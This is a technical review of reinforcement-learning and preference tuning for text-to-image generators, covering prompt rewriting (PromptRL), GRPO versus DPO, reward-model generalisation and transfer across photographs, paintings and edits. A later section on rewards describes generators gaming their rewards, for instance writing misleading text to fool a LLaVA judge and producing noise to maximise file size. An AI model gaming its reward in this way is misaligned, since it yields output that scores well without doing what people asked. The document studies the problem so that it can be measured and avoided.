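Wang and colleagues describe the rewritten prompts as paraphrases that preserve the meaning, but don't report having people check this. A language model that rewrites prompts to improve the pictures normally adds detail, and it could drop a requirement or add an object that confuses GenEval's detector.

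If 12% of the rewrites were faulty and made the GenEval check impossible to pass, this alone would reduce Flow-GRPO's score from 0.92 to 0.81. The base model would lose less, because it was already failing many of the same prompts.

The base model's improvement is some evidence against this explanation. With 12% of the prompts spoiled, it would need to score 0.72 on the rest to reach 0.63 overall. That would be a large jump from 0.58, but not an impossible one, since a language model trained to write prompts that score well raised "SD3" to 0.77. Having people mark the faulty rewrites, then scoring the generators only on the sound ones, would show whether the explanation is right and take little work.

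### Training a rewriter together with the generator

Wang and colleagues propose varying the prompts during training. Their method, PromptRL, trains a generator and a language model together. The generator is FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters, and the language model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion. For each training prompt, the program does the following:

- The generator makes two pictures from the original prompt.
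- The language model writes six new versions, and the generator makes a picture from each.
- A reward, such as GenEval accuracy or PickScore, scores all eight pictures. The program subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation.
- The generator's update uses all eight scores. The language model's update uses only the six for the prompts it wrote.

The language model also receives a reward of 1 for putting its prompt in the required format. The two models share rewards but have separate updates, so the program never has to pass gradients between them.

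Varied prompts also make the pictures that GRPO compares less alike, which helps because GRPO has little to learn from nearly identical pictures. Using CLIP, Wang and colleagues found that the similarity between pictures for the same prompt was 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 but 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. Rewriting the prompts lowered the figure for FLUX.1-dev to between 0.84 and 0.85.

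The number of pictures made from the original prompt strongly affected the GenEval score. The table shows the score on unrewritten test prompts, with eight pictures in every group.

| Pictures from the original prompt | GenEval overall | Position task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A generator trained only on rewritten prompts did much worse on plain ones, especially when they specified a position. The other tuned models had the reverse weakness, doing worse on rewritten prompts. The drop on plain prompts is good evidence that wording matters, because those test prompts contain no rewriting errors.

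Oddly, one original prompt gave a worse result than none. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures made from a single original prompt keep scoring lower than those from the better rewritten prompts, so training mostly pushes the generator away from them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a correct picture still receives a positive score whenever another picture in the group fails. Wang and colleagues give one score per setting, so part of the difference between 0.83 and 0.77 could also be chance.

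### Higher scores or more tolerance of wording?

PromptRL scores higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, both with and without its rewriter. With the rewriter, it scores 0.97 on GenEval, 0.98 on text accuracy and 24.05 on PickScore. Without it, the generator scores 0.94, 0.97 and 24.01. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with twice as many training pictures and no language model, reached 0.93, 0.93 and 23.85, so the generator alone gained only 0.01 on GenEval.

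These results don't establish that the generator handles unfamiliar wording better, because the rewriter was trained alongside it. A better test is to replace the rewriter. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with Qwen-3, another language model, the GenEval score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, below the 0.94 that the generator scores without rewriting. They attribute the drop to the generator and its original rewriter having adapted to each other.

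This might happen because the reward favours rewritten prompts that lead to high scores but doesn't reward variety. The language model can settle on a narrow style that suits the generator, which then trains mostly on that style. Several unrelated rewriters, or a separate reward for variety, would give the generator a wider range of wordings. Wang and colleagues suggest training with several language models as future work.

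PromptRL may still have made the generator somewhat more tolerant of rewording. Its score fell by 0.06 when Qwen-3 reworded the prompts, compared with 0.11 for Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT when Qwen-2.5-VL did. But the tests used different rewriters and base models. According to the lay summary published with the ICML 2026 version of *PromptRL*, the method improves robustness to different phrasings. Testing this claim would require giving prompts from the same outside rewriter to untuned FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-dev after ordinary reinforcement learning, and PromptRL's generator.

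The rewriter itself carries over better. Without further training, it raised the GenEval score of "SD3" from 0.58 to 0.77 and of another generator, SANA, from 0.62 to 0.70. A rewriter trained specifically for "SD3" raised its score to 0.83, a gain of 0.25 over the base model, without changing the generator's weights. Flow-GRPO improved the same base model by 0.34. The base model therefore probably already had many of the abilities that GenEval training brings out.

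### Rewriting instructions for edited images

Wang and colleagues also applied PromptRL to image editing, where the user supplies a picture and an instruction, such as to remove an object. They trained the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext on 10,000 examples. EditReward, a reward model for edited images, provided both the training reward and the test score.

The untuned editor scored 1.19. When an untrained Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the instructions, the editor's score fell to 1.01, and its score for changing an object's attributes fell from 1.15 to 0.48. Rewriting can therefore hurt an untuned model too, so the falls on GenEval may not be specific to preference training.

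PromptRL raised the score to 1.36 without rewriting and 1.43 with its trained rewriter. The improvement was largest for removing objects, from 0.55 to 1.24. Here the language model receives the original picture and can rewrite a vague instruction to specify what to change and what to keep. The test used new examples from the same data and the same six types of edit as the training, so it does not show transfer to new types of edit. EditReward was also used both in training and to score the results, and Wang and colleagues give no human ratings.

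### From one prompt style to another

A good rewrite keeps the request the same, but a change of prompt style usually changes the request too. *DiffusionNFT* reports how Liu and colleagues' three separately tuned models perform on each other's tasks. Training on GenEval prompts raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.66, and training on signs raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.66. Training for PickScore on prompts written by users made pictures more attractive and raised text accuracy to 0.68, but the model became worse at including the right objects, and its GenEval score fell to 0.54.

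In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two training methods and deliberately included a different prompt style in their tests. They used Janus-Pro, which generates a picture one token at a time, much as a language model generates text. They trained it on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, which describe detailed scenes with several objects, then tested it on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval's short "a photo of" prompts.

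For GRPO, the model generated four new pictures per prompt during training. For DPO, Tong and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt beforehand and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, giving 5,600 fixed pairs. With HPS as the reward, GRPO took 2.9 hours of computing time and DPO took 3.0.

They repeated the comparison with several rewards, including a fine-tuned multimodal model that judges finished pictures and the metric reward, which applies T2I-CompBench's own scoring rules. The table gives the scores. Before tuning, they were 38.56 on T2I-CompBench and 78.04 on GenEval.

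| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 53.11 | 55.10 | not reported | not reported |
| Metric reward | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

On prompts in the training style, DPO did better with all five rewards, by 5.0 points on average. On the short prompts, GRPO did better with all four rewards tested, by an average of 1.25 points. With HPS and ImageReward, DPO left the model slightly worse on GenEval than before training. (Some of the percentages in Tong and colleagues' text are relative changes and others are differences in points, so all the figures here come from their tables.)

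GenEval and T2I-CompBench use different scales, so the ratio of the gains on the two does not measure how much of the gain was retained. Scores on the same benchmark are comparable, so they do show how GRPO compares with DPO and whether training improved the model or made it worse.

Individual skills also changed in opposite directions, which the overall scores don't show. DPO raised the spatial score on T2I-CompBench with every reward, from 20.23 to between 25.29 and 40.76. But it lowered the position score on GenEval with all four rewards tested there, from 76.25 to between 67.25 and 75.24. Both scores measure where objects are in relation to each other, so DPO's improvement on long prompts did not carry over to short ones. Its improvement in giving two objects the right colours did carry over, with the score rising from 63.50 to about 70. GRPO improved position on both benchmarks with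 every reward.

GRPO may generalise better because it keeps learning from pictures the model makes during training, while DPO learns from pairs made beforehand. But the differences on GenEval are small, and a score near 79% on 2,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.9 points from chance alone. If the two methods were equally good and the four comparisons were independent, one of them would win all four about one time in eight.

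Tong and colleagues had GPT-4o write new training prompts in the same categories and repeated the experiment with HPS as the reward. Adding these prompts changed the order.

| Training prompts | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| Twice as many | 50.67 | 54.12 | 80.28 | 78.88 |
| Three times as many | 51.11 | 54.30 | 78.21 | 79.25 |

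With the largest set, DPO scored a point higher than GRPO on the short prompts. So GRPO does not always have the advantage, and its lead elsewhere may partly reflect DPO's greater need for varied prompts. For DPO, tripling the prompts added only 0.40 points in the training style but 1.94 on GenEval, so a test in the training style alone would have missed most of the benefit. However, the larger sets took proportionally more computing time, so the gain may not come entirely from variety.

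Making more pictures for each of the original prompts worked less well. With 16 pictures per prompt instead of four, DPO's GenEval score fell to 75.30 and its T2I-CompBench score to 52.85. Choosing the best and worst of 16 pictures gives pairs with a larger difference in reward, but those pictures' scores are also more likely to reflect peculiarities of the reward model. GRPO's GenEval score peaked at 80.29 with eight pictures per prompt and was 78.50 with 16.

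### Reward models that generalise better

Tong and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that works well on unfamiliar prompts produces a generator that also works well on them. To test the reward models alone, they had the untuned generator make four pictures for each GenEval prompt and had each reward model choose one. The chosen pictures scored 82.14 with HPS, 82.41 with ImageReward and 84.49 with UnifiedReward. The generators trained with these reward models ranked in the same order under both GRPO and DPO.

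The ranking covers only three reward models, because the selection test did not include the metric reward. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a match by chance is quite possible. The match under DPO is also not independent of the one under GRPO, since both used the same reward models. HPS and ImageReward differ by less than half a point in every GenEval comparison. The results mainly show that UnifiedReward did better than the other two on this generator. Unlike them, it is built on a large multimodal language model, so its size or training data could be responsible.

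Tong and colleagues also ran the selection test on GenEval, the benchmark they then used to test the tuned generators. A reward model that can recognise correct GenEval pictures would be expected to help on that benchmark. To find out whether how well a reward model generalises matters more broadly, researchers would need to rank many reward models on one prompt style and test the tuned generators on another. Using several generators would show whether the pattern is specific to Janus-Pro.

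On GenEval, selecting among the untuned generator's pictures worked better than any of the training in this study. Selection with HPS, which finished last among the selection methods, scored 82.14, while the best tuned model scored 80.99. Selection requires generating four times as many pictures for each one the user receives, but it doesn't change the weights, so it cannot make the generator worse at following short prompts.

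## Transfer between photographs, paintings, sketches and edited images

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on human choices between photographs and uses it to tune a generator, and a user then asks the generator for a pencil sketch. The reward model may not reliably score good sketches above bad ones, and the tuned generator may produce sketches no better than the base model's.

A reward model that scores sketches accurately won't necessarily improve the generator's sketches, because it affects the generator only through the pictures it scores during training. If all the training prompts are for photographs, the reward model's accuracy on sketches has no effect on the generator's weights. Training on photographs might still improve the sketches, even if the reward model would score sketches inaccurately, because the generator uses the same weights for both.

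### Can a reward model judge unfamiliar kinds of image?

In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that adapts pictures to one person's taste. It uses PrefDisc, a multimodal language model, to predict whether the person would like a new picture, given others they liked and disliked. They trained PrefDisc on generated pictures and the judgements of about 40,000 simulated users. Another language model simulated these users, based on tastes assigned to them.

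To test PrefDisc on kinds of image absent from its training, Mo and colleagues gave it eight pairs of pictures as a user's history. It then judged 120 further pairs drawn from ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-Sketch. Its judgements matched the labels on 91 pairs (75.8%), with a margin of error of about 8 points. Mo and colleagues don't give separate results for photographs and sketches.

PickScore, itself a reward model, supplied the labels, so the test measures PrefDisc's agreement with another model. PickScore may also be wrong about sketches. *HPSv3* reports that PickScore predicted human choices with 65.6% accuracy on HPDv3, a newer dataset that includes professional photographs. If PickScore were as accurate on the 120 pairs, and PrefDisc were equally likely to disagree with it whether it was right or wrong, PrefDisc would match human choices on about 58% of the pairs (0.758 × 0.656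 + 0.242 × 0.344). Without the second assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 41% to 90%.

PrefDisc did poorly at predicting real people's choices, even on generated pictures. For users of Pick-a-Pic it was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while ten experts reached 57.6%. Its higher agreement with PickScore may therefore come from general standards of quality that both models share, rather than from the eight pairs of liked and disliked pictures in the history. Swapping the liked and disliked pictures would test this, since PrefDisc should then reverse many of its choices if it relies on the history.

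The test on photographs and sketches involved only the judge. Mo and colleagues show sample pictures from the generator for five users and five prompts that name a style, medium or palette. The pictures suggest that a user's taste can persist when the prompt sets the medium, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Human choices on a wider range of pictures

*HPSv3* provides a larger test with human labels. The table shows how often several scorers predicted people's choices on the test sets of HPDv2 (the data behind Human Preference Score v2) and HPDv3.

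| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

All the older scorers lost at least 14 points. Inconsistent labels are an unlikely cause, because annotators agreed more often on HPDv3 (76.5% on average) than on HPDv2 (59.9%). But HPDv3 adds newer generators and new prompts as well as professional photographs, so the drop isn't due to the kind of image alone. HPSv3's own result isn't evidence of transfer, because HPSv3 was trained on the same kinds of image.

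Broader data seems to help only if the network is capable enough to learn from it. *HPSv3* includes results that fit into a two-by-two comparison of accuracy on HPDv3:

| Network | Trained on HPDv2 | Trained on the full, wider data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 66.6% | 76.9% |

Together, the larger network and the wider data added more than 11 points, but neither helped much alone. CLIP was trained on the wider data with the same settings as the larger network, and might have done better with settings chosen for it.

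These accuracies cover each dataset as a whole. Both papers also publish scores by category, but those show how highly the scorer rates different generators, not how often its preferences match people's. *HPSv3* uses 12 categories, such as food, arts and science. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 1.73 points higher than Stable Diffusion XL on food and 1.17 lower on science. Gemini's science pictures may be worse, or the scorer may undervalue their style. Only human choices within that category could show which explanation is right. The same applies to Wu and colleagues' scores for animation, concept art, painting and photo prompts.

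Wu and colleagues report how often HPS v2 agreed with people for each pair of image sources. The ten sources were nine image generators and COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. When one picture was a photograph, agreement ranged from 74% to 96%. The lowest figure was for photographs against pictures from DALL·E 2, where two human raters agreed with each other only 67.3% of the time. But HPS v2 had trained on COCO photographs, so they were not a new kind of image for it.

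Wu and colleagues kept five generators out of HPS v2's training, which allows a better test of generalisation. Across the 45 possible pairings of image sources, HPS v2 usually predicted people's choices more often than two raters agreed with each other, as expected of a scorer that has learned the average taste. It fell short in only six pairings, all involving VQGAN+CLIP, one of the five held-out generators. In two of those six, it was right 51.5% of the time, little better than chance.

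HPS v2 coped with four of the five unfamiliar generators but struggled with VQGAN+CLIP, so reward models don't always fail on pictures from new generators. VQGAN+CLIP repeatedly adjusts a picture so that CLIP scores it as a better match for the prompt. HPS v2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so it may have inherited some of the weaknesses that this process exploits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because FuseDream, another of the unfamiliar generators, also uses CLIP in this way and caused much less trouble.

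### A preference for one medium over another

A scorer can rank paintings correctly against paintings, and photographs against photographs, yet still be unfair between the two. As a simple model, suppose its reward is

reward = quality + bonus for the medium.

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of 1 to the score of every painting. For the prompt "a fox in the snow", a painting of quality 5.0 would score 6.0 and beat a photograph of quality 5.5, so training would make the generator produce paintings more often. A test that compares pictures only within one medium would not reveal this, because two paintings get the same bonus and their ranking depends only on quality.

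The LAION aesthetic predictor seems to be biased towards paintings. According to *HPSv3*, the open-source aesthetic model strongly favours oil paintings, so the researchers trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated pictures and used that to select photographs. The bias may be one reason why generators tuned for aesthetics drift from photographs to drawings. The predictor scores an image without using the prompt, so it can favour a painting even when the prompt specifies a photograph. A reward that also takes the prompt into account could partly offset this.

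### Gains by style after tuning

The table shows how much two kinds of preference tuning raised Stable Diffusion v1.4's HPS v2 score in each style. Wu and colleagues tested a version tuned with the first Human Preference Score, whose data came from Discord users and favoured certain styles. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) gives results for ReFL, which adjusts the generator by following the reward model's gradient.

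| Tuning | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Human Preference Score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ReFL | 7.20 | 7.81 | 7.81 | 6.47 |

Both models improved in every style, but least on photographs. The gain on photographs was about 59% of the average for the other three styles for the first model and 85% for the second. Preferences may carry over less well to photographs, but the photo prompts are also captions from COCO, while the others are cleaned-up prompts from users of image generators. The comparison also does not keep any style out of training, since the HPDv2 training set used in the 2023 paper includes 28,172 COCO prompts.

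Higher scores in every style can also hide unwanted transfer. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* shows examples of what it calls over-generalisation, in which a preference for detail carries over to prompts that ask for a simple drawing, and the tuned model produces a detailed picture instead.

The instructions for human raters may contribute to this. Wu and colleagues told their raters to rank a more attractive and realistic picture above one that matched the prompt better. They intended the rule for distorted and blurry pictures, where it makes sense, but it could also lead raters to prefer a rich illustration to the plain sketch that the prompt requested. A reward model trained on such choices would learn its raters' preference correctly and still score the wrong picture higher for someone who wants a sketch.

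### Training on photographs and testing on anime

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, tuned generators on photographs alone and had people judge other kinds of picture. They started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3 and made the training pairs as follows:

1. A program kept the 10,475 photographs with above-average colourfulness.
2. One network located the main subject of each photograph, and an older generator redrew that part from the caption, usually badly. The original became the preferred picture and the altered copy the rejected one.
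3. PickScore scored both versions. Chen and colleagues dropped pairs with a gap of less than 0.02, which left 4,041.
4. They kept the 512 pairs whose original photographs had the highest PickScore.

Nobody labelled these pairs, but the method depends on many earlier human judgements. These include the half a million choices used to train PickScore and the annotated pictures used to train the aesthetic model that selected the photographs for HPDv3.

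Selection by PickScore accounts for only part of the gain. Tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 without any of these filters raised its HPSv3 score by 0.93, compared with 1.35 for the full procedure. The filters made more difference to its ImageReward score, which rose by 0.06 without them and by 0.22 with the full procedure.

Training has two stages. The first teaches the generator to denoise real photographs better than its own pictures, relative to the base model. The second uses Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues developed to train on preference pairs without a reward model. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO learns from each pair by adjusting the denoising process at every step.

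The program adds noise to both pictures and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. Let D be the squared error of the model in training minus the squared error of a frozen copy. Diffusion-DPO then reduces

loss = −log σ(−βT × (D(preferred) − D(rejected))),

where σ is the logistic function, T is the number of noise levels, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model becomes better at denoising the preferred picture and worse at denoising the rejected one.

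The second stage of Chen and colleagues' training uses pairs of photographs with the same background and layout, so it should mainly teach the model to draw the subject well, which could help in any medium. The first stage is more specific to photographs, but it increased predicted preference more. Used alone on Stable Diffusion v1.5, it raised the HPSv3 score by 0.85, compared with 0.13 for the second stage alone. The second stage improved technical quality more, raising the DeQA score by 0.23, compared with 0.05 for the first.

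Chen and colleagues also tested on PartiPrompts, a varied set of prompts. The table compares their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the base model and ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 22.54 | 1.11 | 8.97 | 4.00 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 | 22.75 | 1.22 | 9.41 | 3.88 |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | 22.90 | 1.27 | 10.66 | 4.20 |

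Training on captioned photographs helped with the broad mix of requests in PartiPrompts, but Chen and colleagues report only a single average for the whole list, so we can't tell how much it helped with non-photographic ones. The rise in PickScore is the weakest evidence in the table because PickScore was also used to help choose the training pairs.

The human study is more informative. Eighteen participants compared pictures for 60 prompts from HPDv2, with 15 each for anime, concept art, paintings and photographs. The tuned model won a prompt if most participants preferred its picture. Against the base model, it won 11 of the 15 anime prompts and 11 of the 15 concept-art prompts (73.3% each). Against Diffusion-DPO, it won 9 anime prompts and 10 concept-art prompts.

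This is at least some direct evidence from human judgments that a preference learned from photographs can improve other kinds of picture. If people had no preference between the tuned and base models, the tuned model would win on 22 or more of 30 prompts less than 1% of the time. Its advantage over Diffusion-DPO is much less certain, since 19 or more wins would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

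Chen and colleagues don't give separate results for paintings or photographs, so readers can't tell whether the gain was smaller for anime than for photographs. The participants answered the question "Which image do you prefer given the prompt?", and their answers don't show whether they still saw the picture as anime. One of the samples that Chen and colleagues describe as having more realistic lighting and more natural colours was meant to be an anime illustration, where not everyone would want those changes.

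The choice of training pictures also mattered. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated pictures from the website Civitai, Stable Diffusion v1.5's gain rose from 0.39 to 0.92 on PickScore and from 1.35 to 2.69 on HPSv3. Its other four scores were higher too. The test prompts came from users of Pick-a-Pic, and the Civitai pictures may have been closer to what those users ask for. Another possibility is that the scorers give higher scores to pictures that look AI-generated, because they were trained largely on such pictures. Human ratings of both versions would help decide between these explanations.

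### From making pictures to editing them

A text-to-image model can also edit an existing picture. One common way is to add some noise to the picture and then denoise it with a prompt that describes the desired result. With more noise, the model can change more of the picture but keeps less of the original.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) claims that tuning on text-to-image preferences also improves editing, because the model gets better at following complex instructions. It shows sample edits from TEd-bench, a set of editing tasks with written instructions. The samples make the claim plausible, but comparing the success rates of the base and tuned models on the same edits would provide much stronger evidence.

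One reason to expect only partial transfer to image editing is that a good edit leaves alone whatever the user did not ask to change. A model can't learn this directly from text-to-image preference data, which contains no original picture. If it has learned to make everything more attractive, it may alter too much.

The other reason is that an edit starting from a partly noised picture skips the early denoising steps, and the original picture already determines much of the layout. In Bhatnagar's switching experiment, most of the gain on GenEval depended on those early steps. Improvements in the arrangement of objects may therefore carry over poorly, while improvements in detail and texture, which form later, may carry over better. PromptRL's editing results can't be used to test this prediction because its editor was trained on edits.

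A good preference model can transfer to a new use, improving pictures as they are redrawn, without further training of the generator. *HPSv3* describes a procedure that uses a preference model to pick the best of several pictures, adds noise to that picture, redraws it from the same prompt, and repeats. Over four rounds of redrawing, the average HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 to 12.84 with no change to any generator's weights. In a human comparison on 100 pictures, people preferred the results chosen by HPSv3 to those chosen by ImageReward 87% of the time.

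### An experiment that would separate the two kinds of transfer

A clearer test would start with equal numbers of human preference judgements on photographs and on paintings of the same subjects. Researchers would tune one copy of a generator on each set, using Diffusion-DPO so that no earlier reward model influences the training. New raters would then compare both copies with the base model on prompts for photographs and for paintings, and say whether each picture is in the requested medium.

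The ratings would show how much of its gain the photograph-trained copy keeps on paintings. The painting-trained copy would show how much improvement on paintings was possible. With 15 prompts per medium, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 points for 200 prompts.

The same ratings could also test the reward models. Researchers would train one reward model on the photograph choices and another on the painting choices, then check how well each predicts the new raters' choices in both media. If the photograph-trained reward model predicted choices between paintings well but the photograph-trained generator did poorly on paintings, adding painting prompts to the generator's training would probably be enough, without new human labels. If the reward model also did poorly on paintings, the developer would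 have to collect choices on paintings.

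## When the model learns the reward instead of the preference

The same weights that let a generator apply a preference learned on photographs to paintings can also spread a mistake. A reward model matches human judgement best on pictures like those people judged. As training makes the generator's pictures less like these, the reward model's scores can stop matching human judgement. Further training then reinforces whatever features the reward model scores too highly, and these can appear even on prompts outside the training set.

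### How a sound reward can mislead

A small invented model shows the steps. Suppose people's liking for a picture depends on its amount of detail, d:

liking = d − d²/4.

People want some detail, but beyond d = 2 a picture becomes too busy for them. The base model's pictures all lie between d = 0 and d = 1, where this curve is nearly straight. A reward model trained on those pictures learns the line

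reward = 0.75 × d.

| Detail | Liking | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.00 |

The reward ranks every pair of the base model's pictures as people would. Training therefore adds detail, and at first people like the results more. Past d = 2, the reward keeps rising but people like the pictures less, and at d = 4 they like them no more than pictures with no detail. The reward doesn't reflect this decline because nobody had judged pictures past d = 2.

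Measuring transfer with the reward used in training hides the problem. Suppose training on cats moves cat pictures from d = 1 to d = 4, and pictures of bridges, which the training prompts did not include, from d = 1 to d = 3. The reward rises by 2.25 for cats and 1.5 for bridges, a retained gain of 67%. But people like the bridges exactly as much as before and the cats much less.

### Written numbers, noise and cartoons

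Black and colleagues saw a generator earn a high reward without doing the task. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward again depended on LLaVA's description of the picture. The generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture. One example has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Writing that misleads a model about what a picture shows is called a typographic attack.

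A detector that counted the turtles would have rejected this picture, but a second judge that reads text the way LLaVA does might have accepted it. Black and colleagues don't test whether the writing also appeared for new animals, but it may well have, since the trick doesn't depend on which animal the prompt names.

A reward that is measured exactly can still lead to useless pictures if it leaves out something people want. When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for large image files, it eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable subject.

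The change from naturalistic animals to drawings under the LAION aesthetic reward is harder to judge, because some people would welcome it. The drift towards cartoons is odder, since in that experiment the reward was only for matching the prompt. Black and colleagues' two hypotheses have different consequences:

- If the base model associates animals doing human activities with illustrations, its most faithful pictures may already be cartoons. Rewarding faithful pictures then favours cartoons, even with a fair judge.
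- If LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily, the judge is biased, and training could push other subjects towards cartoons too.

Comparing the rewards for cartoons and photographs that people consider equally faithful to their prompts could help distinguish the hypotheses. Higher rewards for the cartoons would support the second.

### Training along the reward's gradient

DDPO needs only the scores of finished pictures. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, also uses the reward model's internal calculations. It works out how a small change to each pixel would change the reward, then traces that effect back through the last denoising steps to the generator's weights. This is called reward backpropagation. DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

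A generator can learn to exploit a judge's errors as efficiently as it learns people's preferences, because the changes that raise a score fastest need not be the ones people care about. In one experiment, researchers deliberately caused this by giving the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarding it when an image classifier labelled the result as a cat. The tuned generator left the animal's shape mostly unchanged but gave it cat-like textures.

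When the researchers trained on the 45 animals with the LAION reward, the pictures first improved and then became nearly identical. Training for average reward alone doesn't encourage variety, because a generator gets the highest average by always producing its highest-scoring picture. The LAION predictor also ignores the prompt, so the same picture can score highest for both a cat and a bear.

Two attempts to prevent this collapse failed. The first randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, so that the generator could not rely on any one part. The pictures still became alike, even with 95% switched off. The second added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. When this reward had a large weight, variety increased but the aesthetic score fell, and some pictures became overly stylised.

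Variety can also fall without collapsing completely. In Meral and colleagues' experiments, the model tuned on PickScore kept about half of the base model's variety among pictures for the same prompt.

The learned style carries over to new prompts. In the sample pictures, a DRaFT model trained to raise its HPS v2 score on only the 45 animals applied the same style to other subjects. HPS v2 tends to give higher scores to colourful pictures that look less like photographs, so a user who wants a plain photograph may see the carried-over style as a fault.

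### What other scorers find

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* changes the training prompts and the reward separately, so we can compare the two kinds of transfer. The table gives average HPS v2 scores, multiplied by 100, on the HPDv2 test prompts. The base model is Stable Diffusion v1.4.

| Reward used in training | Training prompts | HPS v2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
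| None | – | 26.95 | – |
| HPS v2 | HPDv2 | 35.36 | 8.41 |
| HPS v2 | Pick-a-Pic | 33.49 | 6.54 |
| PickScore | HPDv2 | 28.70 | 1.75 |

Training for HPS v2 on different prompts achieved 78% of the full gain, while training for PickScore achieved only 21%. A large gain on new prompts can therefore depend heavily on using the same scorer for training and testing. The other 79% was not necessarily false, because the two scorers were trained on different people's choices and may reward different things.

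The size of the HPS v2 gain is suspicious too. The tuned model scored 35.36, while seven other generators in the same comparison, including the newer SDXL, averaged between 23.55 and 27.86. People are unlikely to prefer the tuned model's pictures by as much as that gap implies. Training had probably moved the pictures well outside the range in which HPS v2 was reliable.

In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three generators to score highly on HPS v2.1, a version of HPS v2. They then scored the results on 400 held-out prompts, using HPS v2.1 and four other measures.

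Their method, FlowBP, first makes a picture without tracking the effect of the weights, which saves memory, and then repeats only a few of the steps with tracking. In the simplest version, the finished picture is the starting noise minus the sum of h × v over all steps, where h is the size of a step and v the velocity the network predicts. The program then uses

gradient of the picture = −(sum over the repeated steps of h × gradient of v).

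The reward model scores the finished picture. Some earlier methods, such as ReFL, instead use it to score an estimate of the finished picture made from a partly noisy one, and this estimate may look unlike anything people judged.

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of FlowBP with four earlier methods. All 21 tuned models improved overall on all five measures, including those not used as the training reward. The table shows the gains for five methods on one generator, FLUX.2-Klein-base. HPS v2.1 values are multiplied by 100, and the last two columns are UnifiedReward's scores for matching the prompt and for image quality.

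| Method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Prompt match | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 14.0 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| DRaFT-LV | 13.6 | 1.31 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| DRTune | 12.5 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| LeapAlign | 13.7 | 1.17 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 15.1 | 1.53 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT, scores about the same as ReFL on the first three measures, but its gain in image quality is half as large. Someone using only PickScore and ImageReward would have missed this. But DRaFT-LV and ReFL had similar gains in image quality on the other two generators, so the difference may be specific to one training run.

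GenEval is a more independent check because it uses an object detector. On FLUX.1-dev, all seven methods raised the GenEval score, from 63.3% to between 65.9% and 69.9%. But in the *DiffusionNFT* comparison, training for PickScore lowered the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. So preference training can help or harm a model's ability to draw the right objects. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the reward, generator and method all changed between these experiments.

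### Better at counting, worse to look at

The opposite case is a reward such as GenEval, which checks the objects in a picture but ignores how it looks, so a correct but ugly picture gets full marks. In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B on this reward with ordinary GRPO, then scored the pictures it made from prompts in the HPS data and DrawBench.

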